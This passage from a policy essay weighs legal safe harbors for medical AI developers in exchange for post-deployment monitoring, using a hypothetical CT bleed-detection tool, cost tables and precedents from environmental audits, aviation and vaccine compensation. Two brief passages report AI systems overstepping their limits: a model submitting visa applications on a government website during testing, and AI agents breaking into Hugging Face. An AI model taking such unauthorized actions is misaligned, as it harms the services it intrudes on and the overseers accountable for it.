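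The safe harbor should also address false and missing reports. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws accused a consultant of lying to the FDA to get the screws cleared. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocked the claim because punishing fraud on the FDA is the agency's job. Courts have disagreed about missing reports. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court read Arizona law to allow a claim that a company had failed to report known risks of a pain pump to the FDA. Five years later, in *Conklin v. Medtronic*, Arizona's supreme court held that state law recognized no such claim. A safe harbor depends on the developer's reports, so without a clause on false or missing reports, a patient affected by them might have no remedy. The simplest solution is for a developer that knowingly files a false report, or leaves out a required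 one, to lose its protection against claims by the affected patients.

Sreekumar and Horton ask how much an algorithm can change and still be the same device for legal purposes. If the FDA reviewed version 1 and version 7 missed the bleed, the patient has a good argument that no federal decision covers the version that caused the harm. The argument is weaker if the FDA approved that kind of change in advance.

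### What AI laws and bills ask for

American laws and bills on AI already use several of these protections, but few of them require anyone to monitor a product in use.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026, gives developers and deployers a defense against the state's own penalties. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its violation through testing or feedback from others. Internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework. The attorney general must also give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem. The act rewards companies for finding violations but doesn't require them to look, though the attorney general can ask a company under investigation to describe its monitoring after deployment. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and most of its prohibitions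 concern intentional misuse, such as designing a system to discriminate unlawfully. A tool that misses 15% of bleeds by accident doesn't violate it. The defense would therefore be of no value to the CT tool's maker, and patients could still sue.

Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required more. It created a presumption of reasonable care, again only in actions by the attorney general, for companies that met its duties. Companies deploying high-risk systems had to review each one for discrimination at least once a year and report any they found within 90 days of discovering it. This is real monitoring, but only for discrimination, so it would not cover a detection rate that fell equally for everyone. The act also exempted many systems that a federal agency such as the FDA had cleared. In 2025, the legislature postponed the act before it took effect.

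Under California's SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, private organizations chosen by the state would certify AI systems. Drafts of the bill made certification a defense or a presumption of reasonable care in suits over personal injury and property damage. The organizations would set most of the detailed standards and could withdraw a certificate from a developer that failed to meet them. They could therefore require serious monitoring and update the requirements without a new law. But a developer could choose its certifier, and certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to require less. For the certificate to guarantee useful data, the state would have to set a minimum monitoring requirement, such as measuring the failure rate at a sample of hospitals.

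The RISE Act and Illinois's SB3444 offer the most protection and require the least monitoring, since a developer could qualify for immunity mainly by publishing documents.

| Law or bill | Protection | Main condition | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas TRAIGA | Defense against state penalties | Discover the violation through testing, feedback or internal review | Rewarded in part, not required |
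| Colorado AI Act (2024 text) | Presumption of care against state penalties | Risk program, yearly review, reports to the state | Required, for discrimination only |
| California SB 813 (2025 drafts) | Defense or presumption in injury suits | Certification by a private body | Depends largely on the certifier |
| RISE Act | Immunity from certain civil claims | Publish documents and update them | Not required |
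| Illinois SB3444 | Immunity for catastrophic harm | Publish safety and transparency reports | Not required |

No US law or bill in the table combines protection from injury suits with a fixed duty to measure failures after deployment. To create a monitoring safe harbor, a legislature would have to combine California's kind of protection with Colorado's kind of condition, and extend that condition to all failures that injure people.

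### Requiring monitoring and giving nothing in return

A legislature could also order developers to monitor and let patients keep all their rights. An order covers every developer, including careless ones that would never join a voluntary scheme, and nobody has to decide how much legal protection the data is worth. If the regulator can enforce the order, it is better for patients than a safe harbor.

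Reporting requirements are hard to enforce, as the White House found in October 2026. Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) reported that the administration had taken a more active stance after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. According to Aydogan (*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026), one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department in October. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, then announced that all AI companies had a national security obligation to report such incidents and repair the harm. It named no penalty or means of enforcement, so a company that had found an incident nobody else knew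 about could still expect less trouble from staying silent than from reporting it.

Even a statutory reporting duty can miss important incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* gives the example of OpenAI agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that California officials said fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

A voluntary scheme can also fail by offering too little. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes an executive order that relies on developers to give the government their models for testing before release. Uncertainty about what developers would get in exchange has raised doubts about whether the order will work.

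A regulator that offers legal protection in exchange for monitoring, instead of ordering the monitoring, doesn't have to find every lapse itself. Lawyers for injured patients have a reason to check whether the developer did the monitoring, because its protection in court depends on it, and they can demand its records. This works best when the protection is a defense, because the developer then has to prove that it complied. Confidentiality works badly because it may hide the records the lawyers need.

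The trade is also worth less to some developers than to others. If the CT tool misses a bleed, the patient may well sue the radiologist and the hospital first. A developer that expects few suits will not pay for surveillance in 20 hospitals to avoid them. The developer of a system that makes diagnoses without a doctor is exposed to more claims, so it could agree to more monitoring in exchange for a shield. But patients would also lose the most from a shield in these cases, because they would have no doctor to sue instead.

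These considerations favor combining requirements with legal protection. The legislature can require what a regulator can easily verify, such as the number of scans, the software version in use and reports of known serious injuries. It can then offer protection in exchange for work that is hard to compel, such as active surveillance at a sample of hospitals.

### The dispute in Washington

A liability shield is also politically difficult in the United States because many officials want AI companies to face more liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, favored holding developers financially responsible under existing law, which they thought would work better than new rules. President Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if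 models got out of hand.

Existing law may not support this plan. Legal experts told Eastland that product liability and cybersecurity laws might be too weak, and there are few precedents for dividing responsibility between the developer of an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) and the customer that runs it. Members of Congress have proposed laws to fill this gap. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

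Greater liability makes a safe harbor more valuable, since a company has no reason to accept monitoring in exchange for protection from suits that would fail anyway. If Congress passed something like the CLAIM Act, it could demand much more monitoring in exchange for partial protection than it could now. It would lose that bargaining power if it granted the protection first.

The task force has moved slowly on new rules. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, but discussed no new laws or regulations there, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In November it recommended a small trade in which federal agencies would limit regulatory liability and allow at least 12 months of flexibility for companies that voluntarily report security flaws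 and incidents in good faith.

Accounts differ on which companies the relief covers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. A Reuters story, carried by The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), supports that reading. It reports that the task force discussed how to get providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. The meeting covered reporting standards for AI developers separately. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* instead presents the advice as relief for AI companies and a reversal of the October warning. Emergent sells software for building apps, and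 its article dates the meeting to November 14, a day after Reuters reported it. The narrower reading is more likely. An AI company that was hacked might still qualify, but the better accounts don't extend the relief to a company whose model did the hacking.

On either reading, the advice offers protection at the weak end of the scale. It relies on enforcement discretion, which agencies may decline to use, and customers of a hacked bank can still sue. (The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 separately protects some sharing of threat data.) The advice also offers relief only for reporting, so a company that never looks for intrusions loses nothing but that relief.

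If the narrower reading is right, the task force divides responsibilities sensibly. Developers must report what their models do, and the organizations that use the models get some protection for reporting. The same division could suit the CT tool. A legislature could require the developer to report and protect only the 200 hospitals, which hold the records of patient outcomes and have no product to sell.

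### Liability without a shield in Europe

The European Union requires monitoring and is increasing liability at the same time. Its medical device rules already oblige manufacturers to run postmarket surveillance. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

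The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless, so good monitoring is not in itself a defense. The directive also drops an option in the 1985 law that let member states cap a maker's total liability for identical products with the same defect.

Monitoring records still matter because a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. These rules could make some makers wary of creating records that would later count against them, but staying ignorant doesn't solve that problem. In countries that keep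 this defense, a maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. The test is what was knowable, so a maker that never compared the CT tool's flags with final diagnoses can't use its ignorance as an excuse if the comparison would have exposed the fault.

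## Setting terms that make firms look for faults and still take care

A company that tests its product in use may produce evidence that later loses it a lawsuit. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how this risk discouraged firms from auditing their own pollution. Opponents can subpoena an audit file, and a disgruntled employee can take it to the regulator. The brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and learned that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on Coors's own disclosure, without which it would never have known of the problem.

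Legal protection makes it safer for a company to look for faults, but it can also reduce the penalties for having them. The terms of a safe harbor have to deal with both effects.

### When it is cheaper not to know

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical CT tool wonders whether its latest update misses bleeds on images from one make of scanner. There is a 20% chance that this fault exists, and checking would cost $0.5 million. If nobody finds the fault, 25 patients will suffer losses of $2 million each, for a total of $50 million. If the company finds it early, the harm will be $10 million. The injured patients' chance of making the company pay is 10% without the company's own data and 80% with it.

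| | Does not look | Looks, no shield | Looks, full shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of looking | $0 | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Expected payment to patients | 20% × $50m × 10% = $1.0m | 20% × $10m × 80% = $1.6m | $0 |
| Company's total cost | $1.0m | $2.1m | $0.5m |
| Expected harm to patients | $10m | $2m | $2m |

Looking for faults would cost half a million dollars and save patients $8 million in expected harm. A company that considers only its own costs will look if it has a full shield, but not if it has no shield, because looking would then more than double those costs.

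The company would also look for faults if the harm were traceable enough, meaning that patients had a good enough chance of making the company pay without its own data. If that chance rises from 10% to 50%, not looking costs the company an expected $5.0 million, while looking without a shield still costs $2.1 million. The company then looks, and the patients keep their claims. In this example, any traceability above 21% is enough.

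Compulsory logs could raise traceability. If the law made hospitals log every scan, with the software version and whether the tool flagged it, a patient's lawyer could show that the tool had missed the bleed, and an expert could compare the tool's results across scanners. The logs might also strengthen the case against a company that did look for faults. But even if patients were then certain to win, looking would cost the company $2.5 million, half the cost of not looking. A legislature should therefore find out how far logs can raise traceability before it offers a shield.

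### What a company should pay for a fault it reports

Forcing firms to publish whatever they find gives them another reason not to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and keeps quiet about bad news. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a firm that is hiding something from one that never looked. When disclosure is compulsory, firms can't hide bad news, so fewer of them pay for the information. Customers learn everything the firms know, but the firms know less, so either rule can be better for society.

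The result is different under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk when they decide whether to buy, so the firm gains nothing by staying silent and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. In the model, injured people are always compensated, but people injured by the CT tool usually aren't, which makes ignorance attractive to the company. This helps explain why traceability matters so much for the tool.

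Polinsky and Shavell add that compulsory disclosure would not have this drawback if the government could also dictate how much firms investigate. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. For example, federal rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) propose that people who report their own violations pay what they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. If the authorities catch 10% of violators and fine them $50 million, someone who reports should pay $5 million, or slightly less. Violators then have no reason to hide, and no more reason to commit the violation than before, because the expected fine is the same. The government also saves the expense of investigating those who report. The discount should be large when the authorities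 would probably have found nothing and small when they already have strong evidence.

This rule needs two changes for a monitoring safe harbor. The people in the model know what they have done, whereas the CT company has to pay to find out. Each check costs $0.5 million and one in five finds a fault, so each fault costs $2.5 million to find. If the company also had to pay $5 million for each fault it reported, it would do better not to look. The payment has to be below $2.5 million at 10% traceability. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) explains that later theorists reduced the payment in this way to cover the cost of audits.

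The other change is that a discount on damages leaves injured people with less unless somebody else makes up the difference, whereas a discount on a fine reduces what the government receives.

The company also decides how carefully to build the tool. Suppose it can spend $0.2 million on more varied training images before release, which would halve the chance of the fault, from 20% to 10%. The next table gives the company's expected cost, in millions of dollars, under four sets of rules. Under the third set, logs raise traceability to 20% and the company pays a fixed $3 million for a fault it finds and reports.

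| Company's choice | 10% traceable, no shield | 10% traceable, full shield | 20% traceable, $3m per reported fault | 50% traceable, no shield | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Extra care only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Looking only | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cheapest for the company | Extra care only | Looking only | Both | Both | |

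Under the full shield, the company looks for faults but stops paying for the better training images, since a fault no longer costs it anything. Patients are still better off than with no shield at 10% traceability, because early detection prevents more harm here than the extra care does. They are even better off when the company has a reason both to look for faults and to take care. The $3 million payment provides that reason only in combination with the logs. At 10% traceability the company would refuse the offer, and at 20% without the offer it would take care but not look for faults.

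With traceability at 50%, the company does both without any shield. It would also take more expensive precautions, because avoiding a fault saves it an expected $8 million instead of $3 million. A partial shield is therefore a second choice, for harms that are still too hard to trace even with logs.

### What happened when polluters reported themselves

The best-studied program of this kind is the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, which reduces or waives only the punitive part of the fine, so the agency can still recover whatever a company saved by breaking the rules. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these firms.

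A draft of the study used a matched sample of 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had reported a violation. It matched each of these with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. After reporting, facilities had about 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the comparison group, or 0.35 fewer a year against an earlier average of 1.7. Nearly all the improvement was at facilities with clean records. Those with recent violations had a 7% drop, which could easily have been chance.

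The matching makes the comparison fairer but can't show what caused the improvement. A new plant manager who takes safety seriously might both report old violations and repair the tanks, in which case releases would have fallen even without the policy. The release figures also came from the facilities themselves. The difference between facilities with good and bad records is still a warning for an AI regulator, because it suggests that joining a program does little to reform a careless company.

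The violations that companies reported are less encouraging. Pfaff and colleagues found that failures to file reports or keep records made up 91.5% of violations under the audit policy, compared with 17.0% of those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. In one batch of 600 self-reported violations, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Before any discount, the agency's fines would also have been lower for self-reported violations, which suggests that they were less serious.

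The terms of the policy probably explain part of this. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm. It is also only a guideline, so a company can't enforce the discount. A company with a dangerous leak therefore risks a great deal by reporting it. A safe harbor for AI with the same exclusions might bring in many reports of late paperwork but few of dangerous faults, such as missed bleeds.

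State laws offered companies more protection, and Guerrero and Innes compared two kinds. Some states made audit reports inadmissible in enforcement cases (known as privilege), and some gave companies complete immunity from penalties for violations they reported. Guerrero and Innes followed 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, allowing for fixed differences between them and for nationwide changes from year to year. Privilege reduced toxic emissions by 15.7% of the average, while complete immunity raised them by 11.7%. When they also accounted for the previous year's emissions, the reduction was 8.1% and the increase was 4.5%. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), reaches the same conclusion about both protections.

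All but two of the 22 states with complete immunity also had privilege. If the two effects add up, a state with both had emissions about 4% below those of a state with neither, while privilege alone would have lowered them by almost 16%. Immunity seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of privilege, as we would expect from the calculation for the CT company. The emissions data again come from companies' own reports, and states may have changed other policies at the same time. But the finding is still a serious objection to full immunity, because the firms studied could save money by taking less care.

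Discounts also work better when companies expect to get caught. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reviews several studies in which firms were more likely to report violations after recent inspections or prosecutions, or if they were in heavily inspected industries or regions. A regulator that offers a safe harbor and then cuts inspections for all firms may get fewer reports.

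### Aviation's protected reports

Since 1975, US aviation has protected people who report safety problems. The year before, a TWA jet flew into a Virginia mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program to collect such warnings from the whole industry. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the collection in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty for a pilot who can prove that they filed a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation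 within the past five years.

These are still passive reports, and flight-data programs go further. A participating airline routinely analyzes flight recordings for events such as an approach that is too fast or too steep, and gives the FAA combined data. Because the airline knows how many flights it analyzed, it can calculate how often these events occur. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA can't use these data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An AI company that compared its tool's flags with final diagnoses would be doing much the same.

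Both programs protect people and airlines from the regulator's penalties, but passengers and their families can still sue. Courts have sometimes ordered airlines to hand over voluntary safety reports in crash cases. Airliners must also carry flight recorders, and federal investigators examine every airline crash, so an airline can't expect to avoid blame by leaving its data unread. In the terms used for the CT example, airlines have high traceability and a shield that covers only penalties.

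Nobody knows how many accidents these protections have prevented. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for measuring the reporting system's overall effectiveness. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but airlines also adopted better ground-collision warnings and training. The programs are better evidence that people will keep sending safety reports for decades without the law taking any rights away from injured people.

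### Care when patients cannot sue

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied how care changes when patients cannot sue, using data from the American military health system. Active-duty members of the armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment at a military facility, but their family members could, and everyone could sue over treatment at a civilian one. When the military closed a base hospital, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber used these closures to separate the effect of immunity from other differences between patients and hospitals.

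Researchers found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said that much of the reduction appeared to come from fewer diagnostic tests. This supports the argument that fear of lawsuits makes doctors order tests of little value.

The evidence from these hospitals is weaker support for protecting AI companies. Families of military patients sue the federal government, so the doctors didn't personally pay damages even to patients who could sue. The doctors also treated patients who could sue and patients who couldn't in the same wards, and probably didn't have separate habits for each group. A software company has no patient in front of it and can save money on every copy it sells by testing less. In that respect it resembles the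 polluters more than the doctors.

The drop in testing also points to a risk of granting legal protection without conditions. Less testing seems to have done no harm in the hospitals, where doctors still saw how their patients fared. But an AI company that stopped checking its tool might have no other way to learn of a fault.

### Paying people who lose the right to sue

The American vaccine injury program began after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several makers out of the market in the early 1980s and officials feared shortages. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 to protect makers from lawsuits while compensating injured people and improving surveillance.

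Under the act, an injured person files a claim against the government instead of the manufacturer and doesn't have to prove fault. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If an injury fits the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For other injuries, the claimant has to prove causation. The program pays medical costs, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It can also pay the claimant's lawyers when a reasonable claim fails. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and the program has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988.

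Claimants can reject the program's decision and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the act blocks all claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

The act also required doctors and manufacturers to report certain injuries, and the government opened a national reporting system in 1990. That year it also began linking vaccination records to medical records at several large health organizations, so it could count both the people vaccinated and those injured. In 1999, 15 reports of a bowel obstruction led health officials to suspend their recommendation of RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, less than a year after its approval. Further studies confirmed the link between the vaccine and the obstruction, and the maker withdrew it.

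A legislature could set up a similar fund for AI tools. If the CT company pays $3 million for a reported fault that did $10 million of harm, the fund pays the other $7 million. With a 10% chance of such a fault each year, the fund would pay an average of $0.7 million a year, or 70 cents for each of the 1,000,000 scans. This flat charge doesn't discourage the company from looking for faults, because the company pays the same charge whether or not it finds one.

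Deciding whom to pay would be harder than with vaccines, because many patients with bleeding in the brain get worse even when a doctor sees the scan immediately. The fund could presume that the tool was responsible if it missed a visible bleed, the scan then waited longer than a stated time, and the patient deteriorated during the wait. The fund would pay some people who would have deteriorated anyway, but otherwise each patient would have to prove that an earlier reading would have changed the outcome.

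The vaccine program also relies heavily on the FDA's strict review before approval to make manufacturers take care, because its tax doesn't vary with a maker's safety record. A monitoring safe harbor would weaken that kind of review. A company that skipped premarket review and paid only a flat charge would have neither regulatory scrutiny before release nor a financial reason to be careful, so the CT company should still pay its $3 million.

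A fund can also end up helping few people. The PREP Act's fund for emergency drugs and vaccines gives people only one year to file and doesn't pay their lawyers. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products and compensated only a few dozen people. A legislature that replaces lawsuits with a fund should copy the vaccine program's injury table, pay claimants' lawyers as that program does, and set a deadline for deciding claims.

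### When a company should lose its protection

The $3 million offer has a loophole. If the company finds the fault, repairs it quietly and keeps no record of having known, patients would have only the logs, which give them a 20% chance of making the company pay for $10 million of harm. The company would then expect to pay $2 million, less than the $3 million cost of reporting. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the damages for a hidden fault have to exceed $3 million divided by 20%, or $15 million. Triple damages would be $30 million, or $6 million in expectation, which would make reporting cheaper than hiding the fault.

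Such a penalty needs a clear definition of when a company knows about a fault. If an engineer's worried message could later count as concealment, companies might discourage engineers from writing such messages or checking at all. The law could instead start the reporting period when a test result crosses a stated threshold, such as a detection rate five percentage points below the published one. Employees can help expose concealment, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear protections for whistleblowers. On their own, though, these protections make it riskier for a company to know about a fault, so they work better alongside a discount for reporting it.

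A company should also lose its protection if it was reckless, for example by releasing an update that had failed its own tests. Ordinary mistakes should stay protected even when they injure someone. If the law excluded every harmful fault, as the audit policy excludes serious violations, it would discourage companies from reporting the faults that matter most.

Protection should end if the company doesn't repair what it finds. The audit policy generally allows 60 days for correction, and a rule for AI could set a similar limit but require the company to warn hospitals immediately. A company that missed the deadline would owe full damages for any injury after it. Otherwise, a company could report a fault, pay the $3 million and leave the tool as it was.

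The shield should also lapse when the evidence behind it goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an audit of an AI company state the assumptions its findings depend on, and that the findings expire once those assumptions no longer hold. Likewise, protection earned by monitoring one version of the CT tool shouldn't extend to a substantially different version that nobody has monitored. The statute itself could expire after five years unless the legislature renews it, so companies would have to show that their data had been useful.

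The law should require the hospital or the company to tell patients about a missed flag, and the time limit for filing a claim should start when it does. The vaccine program generally gives people three years from the first symptom, which is reasonable when parents know that their child had a vaccine. But a patient whose scan waited in a queue may not know that software put it there.

None of these rules will have much effect on a company that can't pay. Suppose the CT tool's maker is a start-up with only $5 million to lose in court. Even at 50% traceability, not looking for faults costs it only 20% × $5 million × 50%, or $0.5 million. Looking without a shield costs $1.3 million, so it won't look. The logs that worked on a large company fail here because bankruptcy already gives the start-up most of the protection a shield would.

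Compulsory insurance would help. If the start-up had to insure against the full $50 million, a fair premium at 50% traceability would be about $5 million without the check and $1.6 million with it, so spending $0.5 million on checking would save it money. This works only if the insurer can verify the checks and sets the premium accordingly. A flat premium would give the start-up no more reason to look than before. The start-up should also pay part of each claim itself, as far as it can afford to, so that it still has reason to build the tool carefully.

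Insurers may not want to sell this coverage, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, and to require the leading AI companies they buy from to carry explicit coverage of AI risks. A safe harbor could require the same of every company that wants its protection. The coverage should continue for several years after a company stops selling its tool, because some patients will learn of a missed bleed only after the company has closed.

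## Writing the surveillance and reporting conditions

A court must be able to check whether a company has met a safe harbor's conditions. If a statute only told the maker of the hypothetical CT tool to "monitor performance appropriately," every injured patient's case would begin with an argument over what that meant. Most AI tools in medicine don't have a monitoring plan that a court could check. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

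### What to log

The log should have one line for every scan sent to the CT tool. Each line would give the time, the hospital, the make of scanner, the software version, whether the tool flagged the scan, when a radiologist opened it and what the final report concluded. The log should also include scans the tool failed to process, because otherwise one could drop off the reading list without anyone noticing.

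The make of scanner can greatly affect how often a tool raises false alarms. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* examines a commercial tool from Aidoc that does the same job as the hypothetical one. The odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, and nearly four times as high when the image contained artifacts, such as streaks. A hospital that recorded only its overall false alarm rate could not detect these differences.

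Hospitals should also record changes in how they use the tool. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators need this kind of context as well as technical logs. For example, if a hospital tells its night staff to leave unflagged scans until morning, a bleed that the software misses becomes much more dangerous, even though the software hasn't changed.

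Detailed logs create a privacy risk because attackers can sometimes identify people even in data stripped of names. The hospitals could keep the logs and send out only monthly totals, while giving auditors the right to inspect the originals.

### Finding out whether the tool was right

The cheapest way to check the CT tool is to compare its results with the radiologist's final reports. These are free text, but language models can now sort them by whether they describe a bleed. In the study of the Aidoc tool, every report that GPT-4 Turbo classed as showing a bleed did show one, and 98.8% of those it classed as clear were clear. *RADAR Real time AI Data Assessment and Reporting* (Flanders, 2025) reported more mixed results with about 16,000 brain scans from 18 hospitals. Agreement between readings of the same reports ranged from 0.14 to 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and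 1 is perfect agreement. The project dropped the weakest models and used the consensus of the others. A safe harbor should therefore require the company to test its report reader against experts before relying on it.

The radiologist can also be wrong, and may be less careful with a scan that the tool has passed as clear. If both miss 200 bleeds a year among about 950,000 scans read as clear, that is one in 4,750, and a radiologist who reread 1,000 of those scans at random would probably find none. It would be more efficient to search hospital records for patients diagnosed with bleeding within two weeks of a clear scan. Another option is to run other algorithms on the same scans and reread those on which they disagree with the tool. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes such a system, which needs no confirmed outcomes. However, algorithms trained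 on similar scans may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that a scan is clear.

Random rereading becomes essential when no radiologist looks at the image. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would do this in the United Kingdom. Hospitals usually check quality by comparing two radiologists' readings, which is impossible if no radiologist read the image in the first place. The article suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software classified as normal. A company that wants protection for such a product should pay for those readings.

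Some outcomes take years to appear. A tool that estimates the risk of cancer within five years can't have its first full set of results until year five. In the meantime, Dolin and colleagues would test whether the patients or images have changed, which requires no outcomes. Such a change can help the company decide where to look first, though it doesn't prove that the tool has got worse.

The definition of the right answer can change too. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically when judged by the new one. The conditions should state which definition applies and require the company to rescore earlier cases if the definition changes, so that nobody mistakes the change for a decline in the tool's performance.

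### When treatment changes the outcome

A different problem arises with tools that predict what will happen to a patient. Suppose a tool predicts which patients will deteriorate in the hospital. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without the tool. It flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Without the extra treatment | After the extra treatment |
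|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Share of deteriorations that the tool flagged | 80% | 67% |
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 40% | 20% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The tool is as accurate as ever and has spared 40 patients, but an auditor who looked only at the observed outcomes would conclude that it had become much worse. Its measured performance falls as the treatment becomes more effective, so a safe harbor that withdrew protection after such a fall would penalize the most useful products.

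Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed share of bad outcomes that the tool had flagged was about 40% too low, and the observed share of flagged patients who had a bad outcome was about 65% too low.

Ansari and colleagues' correction relies on an estimate of how much the tool changed the rate of bad outcomes. In the example, the rate fell from 10% to 6%. Dividing this 4-percentage-point drop by the share of patients flagged (20%) gives 20 points. Adding those to the observed 20% of flagged patients who deteriorate recovers the true figure of 40%. But nobody can observe the original 10% once the tool is in use, so they infer it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it.

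The method recovered the right answers in simulations where every factor affecting treatment and outcome was known. Hospitals don't know all of these factors, and if sicker patients are more likely to get the treatment for reasons missing from the records, the estimate will be wrong. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and tools that make a single prediction per patient.

Hospitals could instead hide the predictions for a random group of patients and see what happened to them. This gives a fair test, but doctors may object once they believe the tool helps. A compromise is to run each major update silently for a few weeks before anyone acts on its predictions. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends silent running to measure a tool's accuracy at a particular hospital. After that, the company could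 base its alarm on the unflagged patients. Those patients' results stay the same as long as the tool affects care only through its flags, as the bottom row of the table shows.

The CT tool mostly avoids this problem, because treating a bleed doesn't remove it from a scan already taken.

### Text without one right answer

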